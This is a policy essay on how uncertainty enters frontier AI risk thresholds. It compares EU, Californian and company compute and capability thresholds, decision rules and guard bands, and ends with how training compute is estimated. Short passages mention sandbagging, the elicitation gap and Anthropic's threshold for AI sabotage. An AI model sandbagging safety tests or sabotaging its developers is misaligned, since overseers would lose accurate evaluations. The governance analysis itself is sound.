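# Single numbers and uncertainty ranges in frontier AI risk thresholds

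## What a threshold is and where its uncertainty lies

In AI governance, a threshold is a line fixed in advance that triggers a duty when crossed, such as notifying a regulator, adding safeguards or pausing a release. Most of these thresholds concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute convened at the AI Action Summit, compares thresholds to the number of hot days forecasters need before they declare a heatwave. The comparison illustrates how thresholds impose order on something continuous. Two models may be nearly identical, but only the developer of the one above the line has to act.

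Governments and companies began to set risk thresholds for AI in 2023. Training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), and many of the resulting abilities were dual-use, so that a model able to help design a medicine might also help design a toxin. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published threshold policies the same year, and at the Seoul summit of May 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to judge its risk acceptable, and setting the threshold beforehand guards against this.

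### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is set on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The count is a total for the whole training run, not a speed. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching that total in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at their rated speed.

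A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, or help a person do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Companies' own safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, and mostly state them in words. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, and almost all were verbal descriptions. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, while still accounting for uncertainty, so that people can notice when a model is getting close to one.

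A risk threshold limits harm itself, by probability and severity. A hypothetical rule might forbid any release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. US aviation has a real limit of this kind, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

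More compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and risk the hardest. Anyone with the training records can estimate the number of operations used, whereas estimates of catastrophic harm rest largely on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds as a first filter, capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds as a guide for setting the capability thresholds. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), regulators use compute as a proxy and the leading developers use capability levels, so practice seems to follow the first two parts of this advice.

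### How one number can be wrong in three ways

One might doubt whether the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is set at the right level, whether a given model exceeds it, or whether exceeding it has much to do with danger. Resolving one of these doubts does not resolve the other two.

The evidence needed to set a threshold precisely is missing. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk from a given amount of training compute is poorly understood, so a compute threshold may be low enough to cover harmless models or high enough to miss dangerous ones. They are also unsure whether it should rise or fall over time. It may need to fall because better algorithms extract more capability from the same compute, or rise if experience shows that models above it pose little risk. Capability thresholds are hard to set for the same reason. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier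 Safety Frameworks* (2025), said the exact threshold for a group of possibly dangerous capabilities was "not clear at present".

Evidence alone would not determine where to set a threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that regulators accept for an event killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion across industries and countries. Some of that variation must come from different views about how much safety is worth. Participants in the OECD discussions warned that a precise probability can conceal the value judgement behind it.

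Whether a model is above or below a threshold has to be measured, and people can disagree even about how to count computing operations. There was no standard method when Heim and Koessler wrote. They wanted to exclude the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, but a recital of the AI Act suggests including it. Capabilities are harder to measure, because a test contains a limited sample of questions and the testers may fail to elicit the model's best performance. Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model did in a test and what a more skilled or persistent user could get it to do.

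The link between the measured quantity and harm is also uncertain. A model trained below a compute threshold might match one above it if its operator uses more compute on each answer, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains. Developers can also transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one through distillation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways a capable model may stay below a compute threshold. Harm depends too on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared for them, which even a perfect measurement of capability would leave out.

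The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler disagree. The case for a threshold depends largely on what happens when a model crosses it. If the developer must notify a regulator and run further tests, a loose link between compute and harm means some extra paperwork and some models going unexamined. A ban based on the same number would be much harder to defend, and Heim and Koessler do not propose one.

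### Ranges, percentiles and two kinds of not knowing

Statistics helps most with the model's position, usually through an uncertainty range, an interval said to contain the true value with a stated degree of confidence. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines such an interval relative to the information available, so two testers with different information may properly report different ranges for the same model.

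A percentile is a value with a given share of the probability below it. Suppose a tester's 5th percentile for a score is 40 and the 95th is 60. The tester then puts 90% probability on the true score being between 40 and 60, which is a two-sided 90% range. Someone who worries only about scores that are too high can use 60 alone as a one-sided 95% bound, because the tester puts only 5% probability on a true score above it. A rule that mentions "95%" therefore has to specify whether it means one side or two. Some AI evaluators already use percentiles in their criteria. The acceptance test in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) allows a system into use only if the 5th percentile of its scores over repeated runs beats a set multiple of chance and the 95th percentile of one error rate stays below a ceiling.

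A range is much less useful without a stated confidence. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) ask assessors to specify whether a range includes every possible value or includes the true value with some probability.

The kind of uncertainty that went into the range also matters. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) distinguish what people can't know, because chance has yet to decide it, from what they don't know but in principle could. Their example is a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The coin already shows heads or tails, so the remaining uncertainty is ignorance, though the probability is still one half. If a trickster supplied the coin, it may have two heads, in which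 case the probability of one half is wrong.

AI test results carry both kinds of uncertainty, chance and ignorance. A model may answer the same question differently on two attempts, and a different sample of questions would give a different score. More runs and more questions reduce the effect of this variation on the average. But testers may also not know whether a better prompt would have added ten points, and repeating the old prompt won't tell them. Benford and colleagues note that a statistical confidence interval covers only the uncertainty reflected in the sampling and the scatter of the data. A long test can therefore produce a narrow range that is far from the true value.

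### A score of 45 against a limit of 50

Suppose a law sets a limit of 50 on a test of dangerous capability, where a higher score means more danger. A model scores 45, with a 95% range of 38 to 52. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the model has crossed the threshold. We also need a decision rule, which specifies what to do when the uncertainty range includes the threshold.

Suppose a duty applies when a model's score passes 50, and a model scores 45, with an uncertainty range of 38 to 52. A regulator who compares the best estimate with the limit would not apply the duty, because 45 is below 50. A cautious regulator might apply it whenever the upper bound passes the limit, as 52 does here. A regulator who wants clear proof before imposing a burden would wait for the lower bound to pass, and 38 does not. The best-estimate and lower-bound rules give the same result for this model,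 but not for one that scores 53 with a range of 46 to 60. The best-estimate rule would apply the duty to that second model, and the lower-bound rule would not.

| Decision rule | Action starts above a score of | Model scoring 45 (38 to 52) | Model scoring 53 (46 to 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate exceeds 50 | 50 | No action | Action |
| Upper bound exceeds 50 | 43 | Action | Action |
| Lower bound exceeds 50 | 57 | No action | No action |

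So the working limit is 43, 50 or 57, and publishing the range does not determine which one applies. OIML calls the three rules simple acceptance, guarded acceptance and guarded rejection. The gap between the working limit and the official one is a guard band, a safety margin whose width comes from the measurement uncertainty. The upper-bound rule resembles the "cannot rule out" standard in AI policy, under which a company treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that it has not been.

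The choice of rule determines who bears the consequences of wrong decisions. Under simple acceptance, a decision about a score right at the limit has a roughly even chance of being wrong. Moving the working limit makes one kind of mistake less common and the other more common, and only better measurement reduces both. The rules also give developers different incentives. A short, noisy test widens the uncertainty range, which helps the developer under the lower-bound rule by keeping the lower bound down, but hurts it under the upper-bound rule by pushing the upper bound up.

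The confidence level is part of the rule too. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 95% range of 38 to 52 implies a probability of about 8% that the true score is above 50, called the exceedance probability. If 38 to 52 were a 90% range, that probability would be about 12%. If the cautious regulator used a one-sided 90% upper bound instead of the 95% range, the bound would be about 49.6, just under the limit, and the duty would no longer apply, even though the model and the test were the same. Which probability should trigger action depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

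*AusClinBench* (2026) tests language models against Australian clinical policy, with a pass mark of 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 items right, or 92.7%, with an uncertainty range of 87.1% to 96.0%. Because that range includes the pass mark, the verdict was "undecided". At the same score, the test would need about 350 items to bring the whole range below the pass mark. The verdict is justified, but somebody still has to decide whether to use the model. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser sensors that detect objects, uses a similar rule with three outcomes: applicable, not applicable and not determined. It warns that "not determined" can hide an exceeded limit. The ISO standard *Statistical methods*, which covers checking measurements against requirements, explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

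A laboratory result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one, so ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, calls for the parties to agree on the decision rule before anyone takes a measurement. Benford and colleagues add that assessors should describe the uncertainty and decision-makers should decide what to do about it. An AI company that tests its own model under its own policy does both jobs. As of early 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still considered it an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

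A point value is a single number with no statement of how far it may be wrong. It can be compared with ranges and probabilities on how accurately each conveys what is known and on how well each lets an outsider establish a breach. The best form may well differ between the two. A range may describe the result of a capability test faithfully and still leave the company that ran the test plenty of room to dispute a breach. A count of 10²⁵ FLOP is a poor guide to danger, but Heim and Koessler note that outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, could verify how much compute a developer used.

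## What the laws and company policies say

Compute cutoffs in law are usually powers of ten, while a company's capability threshold usually describes in a sentence what a model could do or help somebody do. Hardly any of these thresholds come with an uncertainty range, although several texts now mention a safety margin.

### Exact cutoffs, inexact harms

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and it classifies models with those capabilities as having systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount, or of learning that it will. The Act gives no range around the number, though the Commission's guidelines allow an error of up to 30% in the provider's estimate of the compute.

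A provider above the threshold can still argue, under Article 52, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to make the case, and the Commission may reject it. The Commission may also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The 10²⁵ figure therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to argue first, but not necessarily whether the provider ends up with the duties. This procedure addresses doubt about whether compute indicates danger, but it doesn't help a provider that can't tell whether it used 0.9 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

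California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its cutoff is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one, and developers must include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk under the European law but isn't covered by SB 53. California doesn't let developers rebut the presumption as Europe does, so a developer above the cutoff has duties however harmless its model seems. The state also has no procedure for covering a smaller model that looks dangerous. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow SB 53, has the same cutoff and takes effect in January 2027.

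SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no numerical threshold for probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is foreseeable once someone has estimated it, but lawyers could dispute whether it is material.

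OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much the same definition, with a threshold of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion and no mention of serious injuries. On publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) explained that the document shows how the company's practices match the Californian and European rules. The company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes its monetary threshold more than a hundred times higher. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" in its main policy and deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

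SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law sets no capability threshold of its own, so the thresholds depend on the companies' wording.

### Capability thresholds in words

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four thresholds. The first concerns models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not specify how much help is significant.

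The second threshold, for novel weapons, is more detailed. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes give the number of such specialists as perhaps hundreds, the team's budget as millions of dollars, and the harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These details rule out some interpretations but don't specify how often the team would have to succeed.

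Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that might pursue aims their developers did not intend, includes uncertainty in its definition. It applies once it is "plausible" that heavily used AI systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold is cautious because it doesn't require proof that they could, although people will disagree about what is plausible at least as much as about what is significant.

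OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, which means help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because otherwise each new model would raise the threshold for the next one. How much assistance counts as meaningful is a matter of judgement.

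In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find, and build working attacks on, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on how "many" and "hardened" are interpreted. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had met the threshold, the summary in its *Path to Astra* referred to "well-protected systems" and to work "without a person guiding each step". The summary was probably just using plainer English for a wider audience, but a model that needed occasional human help could fit that description and still not operate "without human intervention".

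The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale". Expected harm weights the size of each possible harm by its probability, so this definition comes closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though it has no number either.

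Providers may sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk, which must be measurable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for most categories. OpenAI describes the cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify" capabilities and calls them measurable thresholds, but it defines them with phrases such as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" and "reasonably hardened targets". The company also sets levels of test performance in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but it does not list them with the tiers. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

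### Numbers inside the phrases

The thresholds for AI that automates AI research come closest to being numerical. A model meets Anthropic's if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, "within a factor of 5". On the natural reading, a model that did the work for up to five times what the staff cost would count. The factor of 5 is a tolerance in the definition and doesn't indicate how accurately anyone can estimate either cost. An estimate that a model would cost four times as much as the staff might be wrong by a factor of two.

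The other way to meet Anthropic's threshold is through the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at double the baseline rate, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling and that continuing the trend would bring still more acceleration. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. At double that rate, the yearly gain would be 81×.

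The same arithmetic makes the threshold sensitive to errors in the baseline. If researchers could establish only that the baseline gain was between 7× and 12× a year, the doubled rate would lie between 49× and 144×. An uncertainty of less than a factor of two in the baseline becomes nearly a factor of three in the threshold. The policy gives no range for the baseline or the threshold.

Part of the baseline also has to be estimated. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also twice the fastest extended pace it has seen without them, over at least three model generations. As AI does more of the research, the first of these paces becomes hypothetical, because Anthropic can no longer observe progress without significant AI contributions.

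Anthropic wrote that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has had to clarify it repeatedly. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which, as Anthropic (2026) later noted, readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. An April revision excluded that reading, and a July revision addressed the case where AI merely offsets a slowdown. If progress without AI tools would have dropped to 3× a year and AI keeps it at 9×, AI has doubled the rate in Anthropic's sense, because two years of progress at 3× a year also amount to 9×. But the overall pace is no faster than before, so the model does not cross the threshold.

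OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is also partly a number. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The policy's example is a step that takes four weeks, which implies twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of 9× a year, a full year at five times the pace would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000×, compared with 81× at double the pace. The two companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but their thresholds clearly involve very different amounts of acceleration.

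OpenAI correctly labels this measure a lagging indicator, because several months of fivefold progress would have to happen before anyone could confirm it. The leading indicator, which is supposed to give earlier notice, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that doesn't specify anything to measure.

### False precision and vagueness

Critics can fairly object that compute cutoffs are more precise than current knowledge justifies. They often say the same of thresholds in general, but most capability thresholds are too vague.

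A rule has false precision when its number is more exact than the evidence behind it. Nobody knows whether danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP rather than at 6 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²⁵. But anyone who knows a model's compute well enough can still tell whether it is over a 10²⁵ threshold.

A vague rule has borderline cases that better measurement would not resolve. Suppose a trial showed, with almost no statistical error, that a model raises the share of novices who complete a difficult laboratory procedure from 10% to 14%. Readers could still disagree about whether the model does "significantly help", because success has become 40% more likely but 86% of the novices still fail. A larger trial would not settle the disagreement, since the readers already agree on how much the model helped.

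Vague wording can hide uncertainty. If two members of a safety team disagree about whether a model "significantly helps", one may trust the tests more or have a stricter definition of "significantly", and the wording doesn't require them to find out which. Neither an uncertainty range nor an exceedance probability helps until someone has chosen a scale and marked the threshold on it. For example, an expert who gives a 30% chance that a model "significantly helps" may be unsure about the model, the meaning of the word, or both.

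False precision and vagueness also need different remedies. A regulator can address false precision by publishing the reasoning and the range behind the number, or by making the number trigger something mild, such as a notification. A vague threshold needs a definition, for instance one that names a test population, a task and the increase in the success rate that counts as crossing the threshold. It makes sense to ask how wide the uncertainty range is only after the threshold has been defined.

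Anthropic has a reasonable argument for keeping its wording loose. When it stopped specifying tests in advance in October 2024, it explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or prove too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The current policy still gives no "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic concedes the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer to solve this by having third parties judge the arguments.

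The argument is stronger for tests than for thresholds. A company could leave the choice of test open until the last moment and still commit in advance to how much help from a model is too much. Jackson and colleagues' case for quantitative cyber thresholds depends on such a commitment, since people can't tell when a model is approaching a threshold described only in words.

### Safety margins with and without a size

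In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that just passed could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level. This was a safety margin in the strict sense, but hardly a guard band, because Anthropic had not calculated the factor of six from any known measurement error.

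In October 2024, after thirteen months, Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's performance. The company also had to make an affirmative case that its models were "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer. It added that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied there on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It judged the risk minimal at the time but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

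There was a case for removing the margin, because a margin that nobody can calculate gives little protection. But the figure of six in the policy did let Anthropic check its tests against it, find that some fell short and report this. A similar admission seems unlikely under the replacement phrase, "sufficiently far", because hardly any test result would plainly contradict it.

European rules have since brought back the safety margin. Under the Code of Practice, signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable by "incorporating a safety margin", which must "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The Code's examples include capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to elicit a model's full ability, and safeguards that people circumvent. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but leaves its size to the signatory. Signatories may express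 risk estimates as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate".

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions "appropriate safety margins" when it explains how the company decides whether to accept a risk, but it gives no figure for them and no method for calculating them. An outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI had applied a large margin, a small one or none.

Google DeepMind builds its safety margin into its testing schedule. Its early-warning evaluations use an "alert threshold" meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. As with Anthropic's old buffer, the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. The framework allows for more frequent tests or a different alert threshold if progress speeds up, but it doesn't set a standard gap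 in compute or test scores.

### What happens in a doubtful case

OpenAI says more than the others about how it interprets an uncertain test. Because better prompting and tools may bring out more ability later, it treats the result of a one-time capability test "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". A score below a threshold therefore does not show on its own that the model's ability is below it. This only partly addresses the elicitation gap, because a lower bound does not indicate how much higher the true ability may be, and a safety margin would have to cover that difference.

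The company adds that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows the company applying this "cannot rule out" standard to Astra that August, before the firmer finding in September. However, the Frontier Governance Framework presents the standard as an example of what OpenAI has done and does not commit the company to applying it every time. The final determination rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

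The standard also lacks a confidence level. Nobody can rule out a crossing with complete certainty, so in practice OpenAI must have some probability below which it treats one as ruled out. A company that acts at a 1% chance of a crossing and one that acts at 20% could both say they apply the "cannot rule out" standard, but the second would let through a much larger number of dangerous models.

The Preparedness Framework has a similar rule for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome the problem, they are to use "a conservative upper bound" of the results the model would have produced without sandbagging. That is the right bound for a cautious regulator, but it is hard to calculate because testers need it only when the tests haven't shown what the model can do.

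Anthropic's current policy has no general rule for doubtful cases. In its regular risk reports, the company discusses whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its earlier research thresholds now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

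How much a doubtful case matters depends on what happens when a threshold is crossed. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Crossing the automated-research threshold still makes an external review compulsory if the public risk report omits important information, and it triggers promises to delay development under certain conditions, such as a clear lead over competitors.

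OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Until the company has specified what would meet the Critical standard, its policy is to "halt further development". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the 2025 version for leaving the response to Critical models unspecified and for not discussing the details of the capability tests. If the evidence is ambiguous and the company can't tell whether a model is Critical, it therefore faces either a halt or safeguards that it has yet to write.

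In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated back to 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It did so because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that would cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

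OpenAI has since published parts of that approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, sets out guidelines for structured safety arguments before major training runs. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards from research to external release. As of early December, the April 2025 text still seems to be the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework, so its definitions of High and Critical still apply.

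### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The assessors found that nearly all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated amount of risk the company is willing to accept. Most companies also failed to specify the capability level at which they would pause development.

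For the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The grades cover much besides thresholds, such as safety research and information sharing, so they are weaker evidence about thresholds.

Both gradings predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The finding on risk tolerance still holds, since neither new text contains an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean a safer company. A developer could gain marks by publishing a tolerance of one in a million with no way to show whether its models met it, and its policy would then be falsely precise instead of vague. A tolerance is more useful when the company also publishes how it will estimate the risk and how uncertain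 that estimate is.

### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Form | Stated uncertainty | Decision rule in a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None in the Act; guidelines tolerate 30% error in the estimate | Presumption applies; provider may rebut it, and the Commission may designate smaller models |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | None |
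| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion; probability in words | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice, risk tiers | Measurable tiers that the signatory defines | Safety margin required, no size | Signatory applies its own margin |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" | None | Company judgement |
| Anthropic, automated research | Cost within a factor of 5, or double the baseline rate of progress | None for the cost or the baseline | Company judgement |
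| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, Critical self-improvement | "Superhuman" research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | None | Conservative upper bound if the model may be sandbagging |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, risk tiers | Verbal descriptions | One-time test is a lower bound; safety margin has no size | Holistic judgement; has used the "cannot rule out" standard |
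| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Verbal descriptions | Early-warning gap, no standard size | Alert before the level |

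## How precisely training compute can be known

The European, Californian and New York laws set exact compute cutoffs, but developers have to estimate how much compute a model's training used. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found no standard method of estimation that covered different architectures and ways of training.

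### Two ways to estimate the total

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) describes how a provider can estimate training compute from either the model's architecture or the hardware that trained it.

The architecture-based estimate uses the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, that is 6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

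The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve on training. Suppose the developer trained the same model on 10,000 A100 chips for 12 weeks. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, the total falls to about 0.9 × 10²⁵, which agrees with the other method. At 45%, it would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, over the European threshold.

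Both methods have known gaps. The factor of 6 ignores the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. The formula can also overstate the compute of a "mixture of experts" model several times over if all the parameters are counted, because such a model uses only some of them on any one token. Hardware logs may include crashes, restarts and tests along with the training. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, and a count of everything the chips did would include these repeats, which the formula leaves out.

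Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false declaration. This check is sensible, but it can miss errors. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture-based estimate by the amount of computation the chips could have done at peak speed. A hardware-based estimate that uses this figure will automatically match the architecture-based one. The two estimates can also match but both be too low if a developer leaves a stage of training out of both calculations.

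### What belongs in the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training, and a recital extends this to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines are similar and count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by an AI model). California's statute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under EU and California rules.

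The compute attributed to reinforcement learning depends heavily on how training compute is defined. In a simple version, the model writes eight answers to each question, a grader picks the best, and the developer trains the model on that one. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the answers are equally long, each token kept takes 6 operations per parameter when only training is counted, and 22 when the writing of all eight answers is included. Suppose a developer used 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training, the long initial phase of learning from text, and 0.04 × 10²⁵ on the reinforcement learning updates. Its total is 0.94 × 10²⁵ if it counts only the updates and 1.05 × 10²⁵ if it also counts the writing. The developer needed the seven discarded answers to find the best one, even though it didn't train the model on them.

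This part of the total is growing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the stages after pre-training, and they admit that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. If reinforcement learning updates made up a fifth of a model's total, also counting the compute used to generate text during that training would raise the total by about 53%.

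Whether discarded runs count is also disputable. If a training run fails and the developer discards the result, the run did not update the deployed model's parameters, so on a literal reading it doesn't count. But the developer may have learned from it which settings to use, and so improved the final model. I would be surprised if two companies counted discarded runs the same way without detailed guidance. With distillation, it is also unclear whether the smaller model's total should include some of the compute used to train the large model. If another company trained the large model, the developer may not know that figure.

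Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to find methods that follow its wording but leave compute uncounted. They also doubt that regulators can keep up by writing a rule for each new technique. More accurate measurement would not help with either problem, because a developer with a perfect record of every operation would still have to decide which ones to count.

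### Thirty per cent for the developer, a factor of three for everyone else

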